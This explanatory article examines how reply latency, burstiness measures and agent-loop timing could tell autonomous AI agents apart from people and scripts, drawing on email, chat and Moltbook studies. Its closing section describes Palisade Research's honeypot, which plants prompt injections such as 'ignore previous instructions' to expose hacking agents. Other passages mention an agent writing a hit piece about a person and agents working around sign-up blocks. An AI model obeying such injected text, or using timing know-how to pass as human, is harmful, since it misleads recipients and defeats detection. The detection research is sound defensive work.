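# How timing and interaction patterns distinguish autonomous AI agents from human correspondents

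## AI agents that write to people, and what a recipient can observe

An autonomous agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, including sending messages, without a person approving each one. Such agents now email strangers, post on forums, submit code to software projects and fill in web forms. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and can stop it. A recipient seldom has contact with the operator and sees only the message and the time it arrived.

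On September 2, 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier published two emails whose senders state plainly that they are AI agents, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender of the first, which was signed "Tenner", described itself as an instance of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It said it had a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to bring the balance to $10. Its rules forbade it to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The email listed the obstacles it had met on the web, mostly captchas, blocks on datacenter addresses and minimum account ages. The second email described a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. Of 257 forums that require an application, eight had put instructions in the form to catch AI models.

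In a comment on the post, a reader asked how autonomous these senders were, since people also pose as autonomous AI. "Possibly," Schneier answered, adding that both emails read like AI writing. He had little basis for saying more, because anyone can have a chatbot write a letter as if from an AI agent acting alone and then send it by hand.

In late February 2026, a Claude-based agent wrote to Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, about one of his papers. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, most of a month passed before the operator, a Stanford student named Alexander Yue, came forward. Yue explained that a 306-line program with memory, web access and a limited budget had chosen its own correspondents. Shevlin needed this explanation to settle whether an agent had chosen to write to him. Recipients can't always get one. The Shamblog's *An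 AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes an agent whose owner was unknown when the post appeared.

These senders disclosed that they were AI, but most of the 30 widely used agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) do not disclose this to users or third parties by default.

### Four kinds of sender

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that a system completes tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. Staufer and colleagues require four properties (autonomy, complex goals, the ability to change things in the world, and generality), but a product can meet their threshold for autonomy while its user still plans and works with it, and even reads every email before it goes out.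 A study of timing instead needs to distinguish messages that a person decided to send from those sent without such a decision.

| Sender | Source of the words | Source of the decision to send | What shapes the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The person | The person | Sleep, work, attention |
| Person sending AI-drafted text | An AI model, with or without edits | The person | The same, with less time spent writing |
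| Script | A template | A fixed rule | A schedule or a triggering event |
| Autonomous agent | An AI model | The model, within the operator's settings | The trigger, plus the time the model and its tools take |

People already commonly send text drafted with AI. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) describes people drafting and rephrasing sensitive business email with assistants such as Gemini in Gmail. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) cites a survey of scientists by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing in mid-2025. AI-sounding prose in an email is therefore weak evidence that an agent sent it.

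A script is conventional automation that follows fixed rules and does not use a language model to decide what to do. A single program can run both scripts and agents. One example is OpenClaw, an always-on assistant that anyone can configure and that many of the agents discussed in 2026 run on. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, its scheduler can start either a shell command that involves no model or a full turn of the AI model. If both are set to run every 15 minutes, they start at the same times. The command then does what its rule prescribes, while the model may write something new or nothing, and the time it takes varies. A regular schedule is therefore stronger evidence that the sender is not a person than that it is an agent.

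An account can also be under mixed control, with a person deciding some of its messages and an agent deciding the rest. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, an investigation of a forum for AI agents, found this trivially easy to arrange, because the operator of an OpenClaw agent can tell it to publish a post word for word and it complies at once. Milder forms of mixed control are part of ordinary use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. An "observer" can only read the logs and press an off switch. An "approver" steps in when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk point or needs consent, and can choose the conditions for stepping in. An account with an approver may send nine routine messages at the software's pace and hold the tenth until the person responds, so a single label for the whole account would be wrong for some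 of its messages.

Most readers cannot reliably tell from the wording whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written self-descriptions with 50–52% accuracy, about the same as guessing, although people who use language models daily for writing do far better on non-fiction. Detection software errs in both directions. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the commercial detector Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of human texts that an AI had lightly edited, while GPTZero, another detector, flagged 38 to 49%. Both missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had been through a "humanizer", a tool sold for evading detectors. In *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), only one of five detectors scored above 0.8 at separating human text from rewrites by current models, on a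 scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A more accurate detector would not have answered the question underlying Schneier's post, because detectors assess only a message's wording. A person's AI-drafted email and an autonomous agent's email can have identical wording, in which case they differ only in the circumstances in which they were sent.

### One cycle of an agent

An agent works in cycles. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes how that program takes in a message, assembles the context, runs the model, executes tools, streams the reply and stores a record. Each step takes time, and some steps have effects that an outsider can see.

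An incoming message, a scheduled job or a heartbeat can start the cycle. OpenClaw, for example, can start when a new email reaches a Gmail inbox. Scheduled jobs can be one-time or recurring. A heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals so that it can decide whether to act. In an earlier 2026 version, OpenClaw's heartbeat ran a full model turn every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some login methods. The model read a short checklist and, if nothing needed attention, returned a code that the software discarded. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how the developers have since moved the heartbeat into ordinary scheduled jobs, with a default check still every 30 minutes. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents a heartbeat for the Hermes agent that can run as often as once a minute.

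The pattern that outsiders see depends most on what triggers the agent. When an incoming email starts the cycle, the response latency is the delay between the recipient's email and the agent's reply. When a timer starts it, messages tend to line up loosely with the clock. For example, OpenClaw spreads jobs set for the top of the hour over as much as five minutes, and a Hermes heartbeat that comes due while the agent is busy waits until the agent is idle. Timers also run through the night, although both versions of the OpenClaw check can be limited to set active hours. In the earlier version, the operator had to turn that limit on.

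The software then combines its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and whatever has just arrived into one prompt. An email correspondent sees none of this. The model generates its output from the prompt, which takes longer the more it writes, including any hidden reasoning. Often the output is a request to use a tool, for instance to search the web, open a page or run a command. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. This cycle may repeat many times before a message is ready.

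The recipient sees only a single delay before the reply, though third parties may observe some of what the agent does during it. Zenity Labs planted links in forum posts and within a week logged visits from more than 1,000 different agents. Each visit was a tool call that left an entry in a server log. The delay has no useful upper limit. OpenClaw by default allows 48 hours for a single attempt by the model, and the clock stops while a run waits for a person's approval. A slow reply can therefore come from an agent working on a long task or from one waiting for approval while its operator sleeps.

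Sending the result gives it a timestamp, sometimes after it has passed through another provider. The agent behind the Lemmy survey relayed its email to Schneier this way because its own server could not deliver to most mail services. Many cycles end without a message. When the model's whole output is the marker NO_REPLY and no answer is due, OpenClaw sends nothing, and the recipient cannot tell that cycle from one that never ran. Faults also produce silence. Shevlin replied to the agent that had written to him but heard nothing more because, Fast Company reports, the agent could not read his reply.

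### Who sees what

A recipient has very little data. In September 2026, agents from iLands, a platform where agents offer services for money, sent unsolicited emails to journalists, lawyers and academics. In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo said he had counted roughly 40 in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that its writer received more than a dozen in three days, several of them within three hours. These figures don't show the rhythm of any one agent, because many different agents were writing. When an agent sends a person only one email, that person has one timestamp and no interval to measure.

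The platform's logs contain every message from every account, so its operators can determine, as recipients cannot, whether forty emails came from forty agents or from four, and whether an agent that wrote to Sebo at noon wrote to a hundred others in the same minute. The founder of iLands told Sebo that a review had found no "human orchestration" behind the emails, a claim no recipient could check. He also said the company was working on rate limits and on removing duplicates across agents, both of which require data from across the platform.

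A long record of the platform can still contain few posts from each account. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, analysed 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days on Moltbook, the forum that Zenity Labs investigated. Only 9,838 of those agents, fewer than one in five, had the five posts that Li required to measure their regularity.

A website can observe a third, much more detailed kind of data. When a visitor types into a form, the page can record each key press, pointer movement, scroll and click, timed in milliseconds. It gets this data only if the agent uses a browser, and agents often don't need one. Moltbook's agents post through a programming interface, which receives each post as one complete request, with no typing to record. The agent that surveyed Lemmy also read the application questions through a programming interface. But according to Tenner's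 email, Reddit's sign-up page required a real browser, which would not fit in the memory of the agent's server alongside everything else.

None of the three sees the trigger itself. The operator has the record of what started a run and whether a person stepped in.

### Measuring regularity

An interval is the time between two successive actions by the same sender, so six messages give five intervals. The usual measure of how much intervals vary is the coefficient of variation (CoV), their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is near 0 for a fixed schedule, 1 for purely random timing, and above 1 for bursts with long pauses between them.

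If the gaps between one sender's messages are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 hours, the mean is 4.0 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.06 hours, and the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.02. A second sender with gaps of 0.1, 0.3, 14, 0.2 and 9 hours has a similar mean of 4.72 hours, but a standard deviation of 5.76 hours and a CoV of about 1.2. With so few gaps, the CoV is only a rough estimate. The second sender's CoV rises to about 1.4 with the common correction for small samples, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four instead of five.

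Li applied this measure to AI agents, reasoning that a heartbeat produces even gaps and a person's prompting disturbs them. Li reads a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. The reasoning holds if an agent posts at nearly every wake-up. If it instead posts at each wake-up with probability *p*, independently each time, the number of wake-ups from one post to the next has mean 1/*p* and standard deviation √(1−*p*)/*p*, so the CoV is √(1−*p*). The CoV is 0 at *p* = 1 and rises to 0.5, the edge of Li's autonomous range, at *p* = 0.75. An agent that posts at one wake-up in ten has a CoV of 0.95 without any human prompting. Its timer can still be detected because every gap is close to a whole number of heartbeats, but the CoV does not measure that.

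The coefficient of variation (CoV) also does not measure speed. Dividing by the mean removes the unit, so gaps of seconds and gaps of days can produce the same value. Among the 100 most active long-running agents on Moltbook, *Form Without Function* (2026) found 99 with a CoV above 0.7, which it classifies as irregular. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and this pace, sustained over a great many posts and comments, revealed that they were automated.

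## How people time their messages

People who already correspond by email usually answer each other quickly. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) found that the most common reply time in a sample of Yahoo Mail was two minutes. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day.

The study covers 2 million users and 16 billion emails, but Kooti and colleagues measured reply times only in 187 million emails between 1.3 million pairs of users. In each pair, both people had replied to the other at least five times, a requirement meant to exclude spam and automatic mail. The reply times therefore describe people who know each other, and a stranger would probably wait longer for a reply or get none.

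The mean reply time was 1,157 minutes, about 25 times the median, and the standard deviation was nearly 14 days. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning very long waits are rare but far more common than if replies came purely at random. A few replies that take weeks can raise the mean well above the median, so the median better reflects a typical reply time.

Median reply time varied widely with age and device. It was 13 minutes for teenagers, 16 for people aged 20 to 35, 24 for those aged 36 to 50 and 47 for those over 50. Replies from phones had a median of 28 minutes, compared with 57 from tablets and 62 from desktop computers. The differences between groups are more reliable than the absolute figures. The medians for men (24 minutes) and women (28 minutes) are both well below the overall median of 47, which is impossible if all three cover the same replies, so some of the group figures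 must have been counted differently.

Emails that arrived at night or on a weekend got slower replies. On days when people received more email, they replied faster but to a smaller share of it, and their reply rate fell from about 25% on quiet days to under 5% at around 100 emails. Kooti and colleagues suggest that people with a full inbox check it often and deal with the newest messages. Replies sped up as a conversation went on, but the last reply was much slower. Even with 83 facts about each email and its correspondents, including how fast the two had answered each other before, the researchers' model predicted reply time with only 58.8% accuracy, against about 35% for the baseline.

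### Workplaces and messaging apps

Time of day affects reply times even more in office email. For *Characterizing and Predicting Enterprise Email Reply Behavior* (2017), Yang, Dumais and colleagues timed the first reply to each thread's opening email in a year of messages from a now-defunct technology company. The median reply time was under an hour for emails sent in the morning or afternoon and more than seven hours for those sent in the evening or at night. Replies took 13 times as long for emails sent on a Sunday, and 30 times as long for those sent on a Saturday, as for weekday emails.

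The reply rate for these emails was only around 7% on weekdays and 4% on weekends, partly because many of them were announcements or automatic reports. The emails were sent in 2000 and 2001, before smartphones, so the figures may be out of date, especially for weekends.

People reply faster in chat than in email. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *From What to Respond to When to Respond*, examined 12.7 million replies in three collections of Korean messages. About 60% had a recorded delay of zero minutes, and about 24% took more than one minute. In a separate log of 25.6 million gaps between messages, 27% of replies were delayed. So a reply within a minute is ordinary for people in chat, whereas the most common reply time in Yahoo's email was two minutes.

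Timestamps rounded to the minute cannot distinguish a reply sent after two seconds, which few people could type, from one sent after fifty seconds. *WhatsApp and Instagram chat message metadata (WICM)* (2026), a dataset of 6.5 million messages from the chats of 195 volunteers, has times to a fraction of a second for Instagram and for WhatsApp on iPhones, but only to the minute for WhatsApp on Android.

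People can also be slow to reply to chatbots. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, users took an average of 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) to reply to ChatGPT and 931 seconds (about 16 minutes) to reply to Grok. A few long absences can inflate these averages too. Users took longer on average to reply to longer answers, but answer length explained very little of the variation in individual reply times.

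Measured reply times are more reliable than people's intuitions about them. In a Bielefeld University study described by Nienhaus (2026) in *WhatsApp data show*, many participants misjudged how fast they replied and revised their estimates after seeing their own records.

### Why people send messages in bursts

People send messages in bursts, whether or not the messages are replies. Someone may send five emails in twenty minutes and then nothing until the next morning. If people sent messages at a constant average rate, each independent of the last, their sending would be a Poisson process, and the intervals between messages would follow an exponential distribution, in which very long gaps almost never occur. Real intervals have a heavy tail, meaning that very long gaps are more common than an exponential distribution predicts, and researchers have argued about the reason for two decades.

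Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, attributed the tail to how people choose what to do next. In his model, a person keeps a list of tasks with random priorities. At each step the person does the highest-priority task, and a new task with a random priority replaces it. The list soon fills with unimportant tasks, so most new tasks outrank them and get done at once, while an unimportant task can wait for a very long time. Even with only two tasks on the list, the waiting times follow a power law with exponent 1, so a wait of ten hours is a tenth as likely as a wait of one hour.

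If the person picks tasks at random, the waits become exponential and the heavy tail disappears. The tail also disappears if the person takes tasks in order of arrival, provided that no task takes extremely long. Barabási describes both methods as common in service work and computer systems. On his account, a program that answers its mail in order of arrival should not show the human pattern.

Barabási's evidence came from email records. For the user he examined in detail, both the intervals between emails and the reply times fitted a power law with an exponent of 1. He found no relation between the size of an email and the time the user took to answer it, and inferred that priority matters more than size. But Kooti and colleagues, with far more data, found that longer emails got slower replies, at least up to about 200 words.

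*A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2008) explains the same heavy tail without assuming that people rank their tasks. In its model, the chance that a person starts an email session depends on the hour and the day of the week. Once a session starts, the person sends a few more emails in quick succession and then stops. The short gaps fall within sessions, and the long ones come from nights and weekends. The combined distribution resembles a power law, although neither set of gaps follows one on its own.

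The two models differ most clearly for gaps of about a day. People tend to email during the same hours each day, so the model with daily cycles, unlike a plain power law, predicts a surplus of intervals between 16 and 32 hours. Malmgren and colleagues found this surplus in 83 days of records from a European university. They tested both models on the 394 accounts that had enough data and did not look like spammers or mailing lists. At the usual 5% threshold, they rejected their own model for one account and the power law for 344.

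That comparison somewhat favours the model with cycles, because the researchers estimated each person's daily and weekly patterns and session lengths from the same records they used to test the model. They adjusted the test for this, and they report similar results when the exponent of the power law is also fitted to the data. Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral also rejected the power law for email in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, and judged both the assumptions and the predictions of the priority model implausible.

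### Measuring burstiness

Many studies of this question report a number called burstiness, which Goh and Barabási proposed in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a sender's intervals and μ is their mean. B is −1 for a fixed schedule, 0 for purely random timing, and close to 1 for extreme bursts. It is equivalent to the coefficient of variation (CoV), since dividing the top and bottom by μ gives B = (CoV − 1) / (CoV + 1). The inverse is CoV = (1 + B) / (1 − B), so a B of 0.65 corresponds to a CoV of 1.65 / 0.35, or about 4.7.

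That value comes from *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 6.6 million records of volunteering in Shenzhen, China. It classed two-thirds of the regular volunteers as bursty, and 0.65 was the median among them. *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (Jo, Karsai and colleagues, 2011) measured B for phone users over 119 days. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) gives the value for a Wikipedia editor with about 1.1 million edits.

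| Whose activity | B | CoV |
|---|---|---|
| Phone user with 200 calls (Jo and colleagues) | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Phone user with 3,197 calls (Jo and colleagues) | 0.47 | 2.8 |
| Median bursty volunteer (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.65 | 4.7 |
| Very active Wikipedia editor (Karsai and Jo) | 0.91 | 22 |

All four CoVs are above 1.0, the threshold Li used to infer human influence on Moltbook. They also vary too widely for any single value to be typical of people.

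Short records make message timing look less bursty than it is. With *n* events, the CoV cannot exceed roughly √(*n* − 1), so six messages cannot give a B above about 0.38, however unevenly the sender spaced them. In *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, Kim and Jo (2016) proposed a corrected B without this limit.

### How the dispute stands

Jo and colleagues used B to test how much of the clustering comes from daily and weekly cycles. They stretched the busy hours of each person's week and compressed the quiet ones until the average activity was level, then measured the intervals again. B fell only from 0.202 to 0.174 for the user with 200 calls, but from 0.469 to 0.254 for the user with 3,197 calls. Karsai, Kaski and colleagues (2011) found in *Universal features of correlated bursty behaviour* that long trains of calls also remained after this kind of adjustment.

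Cycles alone therefore cannot explain the bursts. But the model by Malmgren and colleagues includes both cycles and sessions, and levelling out weekly variation in activity leaves the sessions in place.

Ross and Jones (2015), in *Understanding the Heavy Tailed Dynamics in Human Behavior*, tested whether intervals within a session are exponentially distributed, as the session model requires. They used data from 10,000 Twitter users who had each posted at least 300 times. An exponential distribution fit best for only 13% of users, and distributions that allow heavier tails fit better for the rest. They concluded that cycles and sessions explain part of the heavy tail and that something more basic explains the remainder.

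In the Shenzhen volunteering data, Zhang and colleagues found that counting only daytime hours left burstiness almost unchanged. This is limited evidence about messages, because people volunteer days apart and a night adds little to a gap of a week.

Karsai and Jo's review presents priority queues, the influence of past activity and external cycles as possible explanations and doesn't rank them. For email, the evidence is against a strict power law with exponent 1. Daily cycles and sessions are well established, but it is still unclear what shapes the timing within a session.

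### The Hawkes process

A Hawkes process combines a person's routine with the tendency of one action to lead to another. It gives the rate λ(*t*) at which the person is likely to act at time *t*:

λ(*t*) = *b*(*t*) + Σ α e^(−β(*t* − *tᵢ*))

The baseline *b*(*t*) follows daily and weekly cycles. The sum runs over all the person's earlier actions, at times *tᵢ*. Each action raises the rate by α, and this increase then fades at a speed set by β.

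Suppose someone's baseline in the afternoon is 0.2 messages per hour, with α = 3 and β = 6 per hour. Just after an isolated message, the rate jumps to 3.2 per hour. This increase halves about every seven minutes and is almost gone after half an hour. It produces α/β = 0.5 further messages on average, each of which can lead to more. Messages therefore come in clusters with long gaps between them.

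The original Hawkes model, from 1971, has a constant baseline, as *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) explains. Later researchers added daily rhythms to different parts of the model. *Modeling Human Dynamics and Lifestyle Using Digital Traces* (2020) applies a version with a daily cycle to credit card purchases. *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (2025) models posts from Reddit's forum for Ireland, with a triggering strength that varies over 24 hours.

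About 79% of the bursty volunteers in Shenzhen showed this kind of self-excitation. Zhang and colleagues also used language models to simulate volunteers who all made decisions on a shared clock. The simulated volunteers had a median B of −0.14 (a CoV of about 0.75), which is more regular than chance. When a rule based on the Hawkes process decided when each one acted, the median B rose to about 0.37. Other researchers have used such rules in simulated email networks.

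### People who do not fit

Researchers often remove unusual senders before measuring anything. For part of their analysis, Kooti and colleagues dropped as probable bots everyone who sent more than 1,000 emails in a day, which is more than one a minute for 16 hours. Malmgren and colleagues analysed only about one account in eight. The published baselines therefore describe active senders with fairly ordinary habits.

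Jo and colleagues found some phone users with a B below zero, meaning their calls were more regular than chance would produce. Text messages in the same data peaked at around 11 p.m., long after most office email has stopped. The researchers also warn that correcting an individual's record with a group's average rhythm can introduce errors, because people's rhythms differ.

A nurse who always works nights still has a quiet period, but at an unusual time. If the shifts rotate, each week may have clear quiet hours while a month of messages combined has none. Frequent travel has a similar effect. A flight across eight time zones moves a person's night by eight hours on the recipient's clock, and an observer who doesn't know about the trip may think the person never sleeps.

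A shared account can be active around the clock without automation, for instance when a support team has members in London and Sydney. Combining several people's messages also hides their bursts, because one person's activity fills another's gaps. As more people use the account independently, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between messages moves towards 1, the value for random timing.

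Scheduled sending can make a person look like a script. Suppose someone writes an email every working evening and schedules it for 9 a.m. on the next working day. The gaps between emails are 24 hours during the week and 72 hours over the weekend, which gives a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.57. Li inferred autonomy when the CoV was below 0.5, so this person is close to the threshold, and their CoV would be 0 if they kept the same schedule through weekends. A site that blocked accounts for being this regular would block this person, who wrote every email and decided to send it.

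## Response latency

People can take any length of time to reply, but they cannot reply faster than they can read and type. For someone who reads a message of *r* words and types an answer of *w* words, the shortest possible response latency is about

*r* / (reading speed) + *w* / (typing speed)

A person who types 40 words a minute and reads 250 needs six minutes to read a 250-word email and type a 200-word reply. If the reply arrives after 20 seconds, a person would have had to type it at 600 words a minute without reading anything first, so nobody typed it by hand after receiving the email.

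A person may still have sent a fast reply. People paste templates, keep drafts ready and dictate. Dictating 200 words at ordinary speaking speed takes less than a minute and a half. Someone can also paste the incoming email into a chatbot, glance at the draft and send it within about 20 seconds.

A fast reply is much weaker evidence of an AI agent when the reply is short. A person can type "Yes, Tuesday works" in under five seconds, so the many replies within a minute in Korean chat logs are unremarkable. Coarse timestamps also weaken the inference. If a message arrives at 10:04 and the reply is stamped 10:05, the true delay could be anything up to two minutes, and a fast typist can write 200 words in that time.

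A slow reply can come from a human or an agent. Half of the replies in the Yahoo data took longer than 47 minutes, and an agent can easily take as long. An agent that checks its inbox every 30 minutes will start on a message an average of 15 minutes after it arrives, and an operator can add a deliberate delay.

### Where an agent's time goes

An agent's latency is the sum of the time it spends waiting to start, running the model, using tools and sending the result. Some of the waiting happens at the company that hosts the model, where requests from many customers queue for the same hardware. *JS$^2$* (2026) found that generating text is the main bottleneck when few requests are running, and queueing is the main bottleneck when many are. The same agent can therefore answer the same email at different speeds depending on how many requests other customers are sending.

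*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) gives a simple formula for the time an agent spends on model calls and tools. The time for one model call is the delay before the first token (a word or piece of a word) plus the number of tokens divided by the speed at which the model produces them. Tool time is the time each tool takes, multiplied by the number of times the agent uses it.

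Suppose a model needs one second to start and writes 100 tokens a second. A 200-word reply is roughly 270 tokens, so it takes 3.7 seconds. If the model first generates 6,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the total rises to about 64 seconds. If it also does five rounds of research, each with 500 tokens of output and a two-second web search, every round adds eight seconds, including the one-second start, and the total reaches 104 seconds.

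The delay before the first token grows with the length of the prompt. Epoch AI timed four 2026 models with reasoning switched off and found that this growth was close to linear for Claude models and had a larger quadratic component for GPT models. An agent may therefore take longer to start replying late in a long email thread, though probably not by enough to notice, whereas people tend to speed up as a conversation goes on.

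The model's share of an agent's running time depends on the task. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model took 71–98% of the time. *JS$^2$* measured almost 100% for short coding problems but 60–72% for questions that needed a web search. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), searching a local document collection took 62% of the time on question-answering tasks, and latency rose with the number of steps. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that something other than the model took most of the time in five of the ten applications it examined. For an agent that operates a desktop computer, the simulated desktop alone took over 70%.

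Tools also make latency hard to predict. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) attributed 13–48% of latency to tools and up to 9% to the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. Tool call times varied by several orders of magnitude, so one slow website can increase the reply time from seconds to minutes.

Some of an agent's delay may come from waiting for a person. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed 253,391 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and measured the delay around each call, excluding the tool's own running time. The median was 0.13 seconds, but for one call in a hundred it was 10 seconds or more. *TraceLab* suggests that these long delays come from commands that needed approval.

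Sending a message usually adds little delay, but some mail servers refuse the first message from an unfamiliar sender, whether a person or an agent, and accept it only when the sending server tries again minutes later.

### How long agents take in practice

The range of agents' response times has widened, mostly at the slow end, because agents now do longer pieces of work before they stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These were coding sessions with a user present, so the figures are a better guide to the possible range than to how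 fast an email agent replies.

Reasoning adds time even without tools. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, which includes models from late 2026, the shortest time per task is half a minute, for GPT-6 Luna at low reasoning effort. The next shortest is a minute and a half. Artificial Analysis calculates these times from each model's speed and the number of tokens it generates on test questions that are harder than most emails.

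*Honeyval* (2026) had language models play the part of a web server and answer each request. GPT 5.4 Nano had a median latency of 4.3 seconds, and even the fastest Gemini Flash models took more than three seconds. In their logs, the hacking agents that attacked these servers repeatedly cited slow responses and timeouts as evidence that a server was fake, but the slower models were not clearly detected more often.

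The largest public record of agents replying to each other comes from Moltbook. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) measured the time to the first direct reply for 223,316 comments from the forum's first week. Only 9.6% got a direct reply, and the median delay for those was 4.55 seconds.

| Type of forum | Comments that got a reply | Median delay | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and casual | 10.95% | 4.5 seconds | 25 seconds |
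| Building and technical | 1.72% | 104 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Philosophy | 1.80% | 103 seconds | 48 minutes |
| All, including types not shown | 9.60% | 4.6 seconds | 50 seconds |

About 85% of the comments were in social and casual forums, so the overall median mostly reflects reply times there. In technical and philosophical forums, the typical reply took more than 20 times as long. Eziz's data cannot show whether the agents in those forums reasoned for longer, visited less often or were different agents. The data also cannot separate autonomous agents from those that people were guiding, and have a gap of nearly 42 hours.

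Other studies of Moltbook measured the time from a post to its first comment. *Form Without Function* found a median of 55 seconds, with a tenth of first comments arriving within six seconds and 7.5% after more than a day. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a median of 24 seconds but a mean of eight minutes. These figures make individual agents look faster than they are, because they include only the first agent to comment on each post.

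Suppose 22 agents each wake every 30 minutes, on independent schedules, and comment on any new post they find. Ignoring writing time, the median wait for the first comment is 30 × (1 − 0.5^(1/22)) minutes, or about 56 seconds, even though each individual agent takes 15 minutes on average. A busy forum of people would also produce quick first comments for the same reason.

Models have a minimum latency too. *Form Without Function* describes a Moltbook account that made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No current model can read a post and write a comment that quickly, so the account must have used ready-made text, sent comments in batches or run many copies of a model at once. Such speed is strong evidence of automation, but it suggests a script at least as much as an agent.

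### Chat bots in 2007

Timing tests for automated senders are older than language models. For *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2008), Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues collected 1,440 hours of logs from Yahoo's public chat rooms, where bots posted spam links. They labelled users by hand as human, bot or ambiguous and found 14 types of bot. *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2011), the journal version, reports 16.

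One study measured the entropy of the gaps between each sender's messages, which is low when the gaps are predictable. It classified a sender as a bot if its entropy was lower than that of about 99% of people. Two versions of the test, each applied to samples of 100 messages, caught every bot that posted on a fixed timer. At least one version also caught every bot that used random delays, because those delays were distributed differently from human ones. One version wrongly flagged 7 of 1,713 human samples, and the other flagged 11.

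Both versions of the test performed poorly on bots that responded to other users: one detected 1 of 30 samples and the other detected 4. Such a bot might wait for a message ending in a question mark and then post a vague answer with a link. Because people's messages triggered these bots, the gaps between the bots' posts were irregular, like those in human conversation. The settings file for one such bot also let its operator set a typing speed, so that longer answers took longer to appear.

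Like the responding bots, an AI agent that wakes when an email arrives gets its timing from its correspondents. But Gianvecchio and colleagues tested the gaps between a bot's own messages, not the delay after each trigger, where an unusually fast reply would show up. One of their entropy tests also detected a pattern in the lengths of the responding bots' messages in all 30 samples. Those bots filled in templates, whereas a language model writes each message afresh, so its message lengths may not show the same pattern.

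### Palisade Research's honeypot

Speed alone cannot separate an agent from a script, since both can be faster than a person. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) therefore combined a response-time test with a test of whether the sender could understand language. A honeypot is a decoy server that looks poorly protected, so that attackers break in and reveal their methods. Palisade Research designed this one in 2024 to imitate a server that people log in to over SSH, the usual way to type commands on a remote computer.

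The researchers hid prompt injections in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in files on the server. A prompt injection is text meant to make a language model abandon its task and do something else, such as answer a simple question. A script would ignore the instruction because it cannot interpret it. A person could follow it but would need time to read and type, while a language model could follow it quickly. If an attacker followed the instruction, the server then prompted it to reveal its operator's instructions.

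The researchers first tried this on hacking agents they had built with GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time. The familiar "ignore previous instructions" worked 82% of the time on one agent design and 6% on another. Text presented as an important message worked every time on both designs, but it got the agent to reveal its own instructions in only 40% of attempts.

Reworr and Volkov also timed 173 responses from these agents, 76 of them to prompt injections. The mean was 1.20 seconds and the median 1.06, and they set the threshold at 1.7 seconds. Ordinary bots attacking the public server were faster, with a mean of 0.67 seconds over 13,638 intervals. The threshold could therefore separate agents from people, but only the language test could separate them from scripts. For people, Reworr and Volkov report only that testers needed "several seconds", so the timing test's false positive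 rate is unknown.

The honeypot then ran for about three months on ten internet addresses in several countries. To attract attackers, the researchers gave it domain names that looked sensitive and listed it on search engines that hackers use. It recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents, about one per million interactions. One attacker can make many interactions, so this rate is not the share of attackers that were agents.

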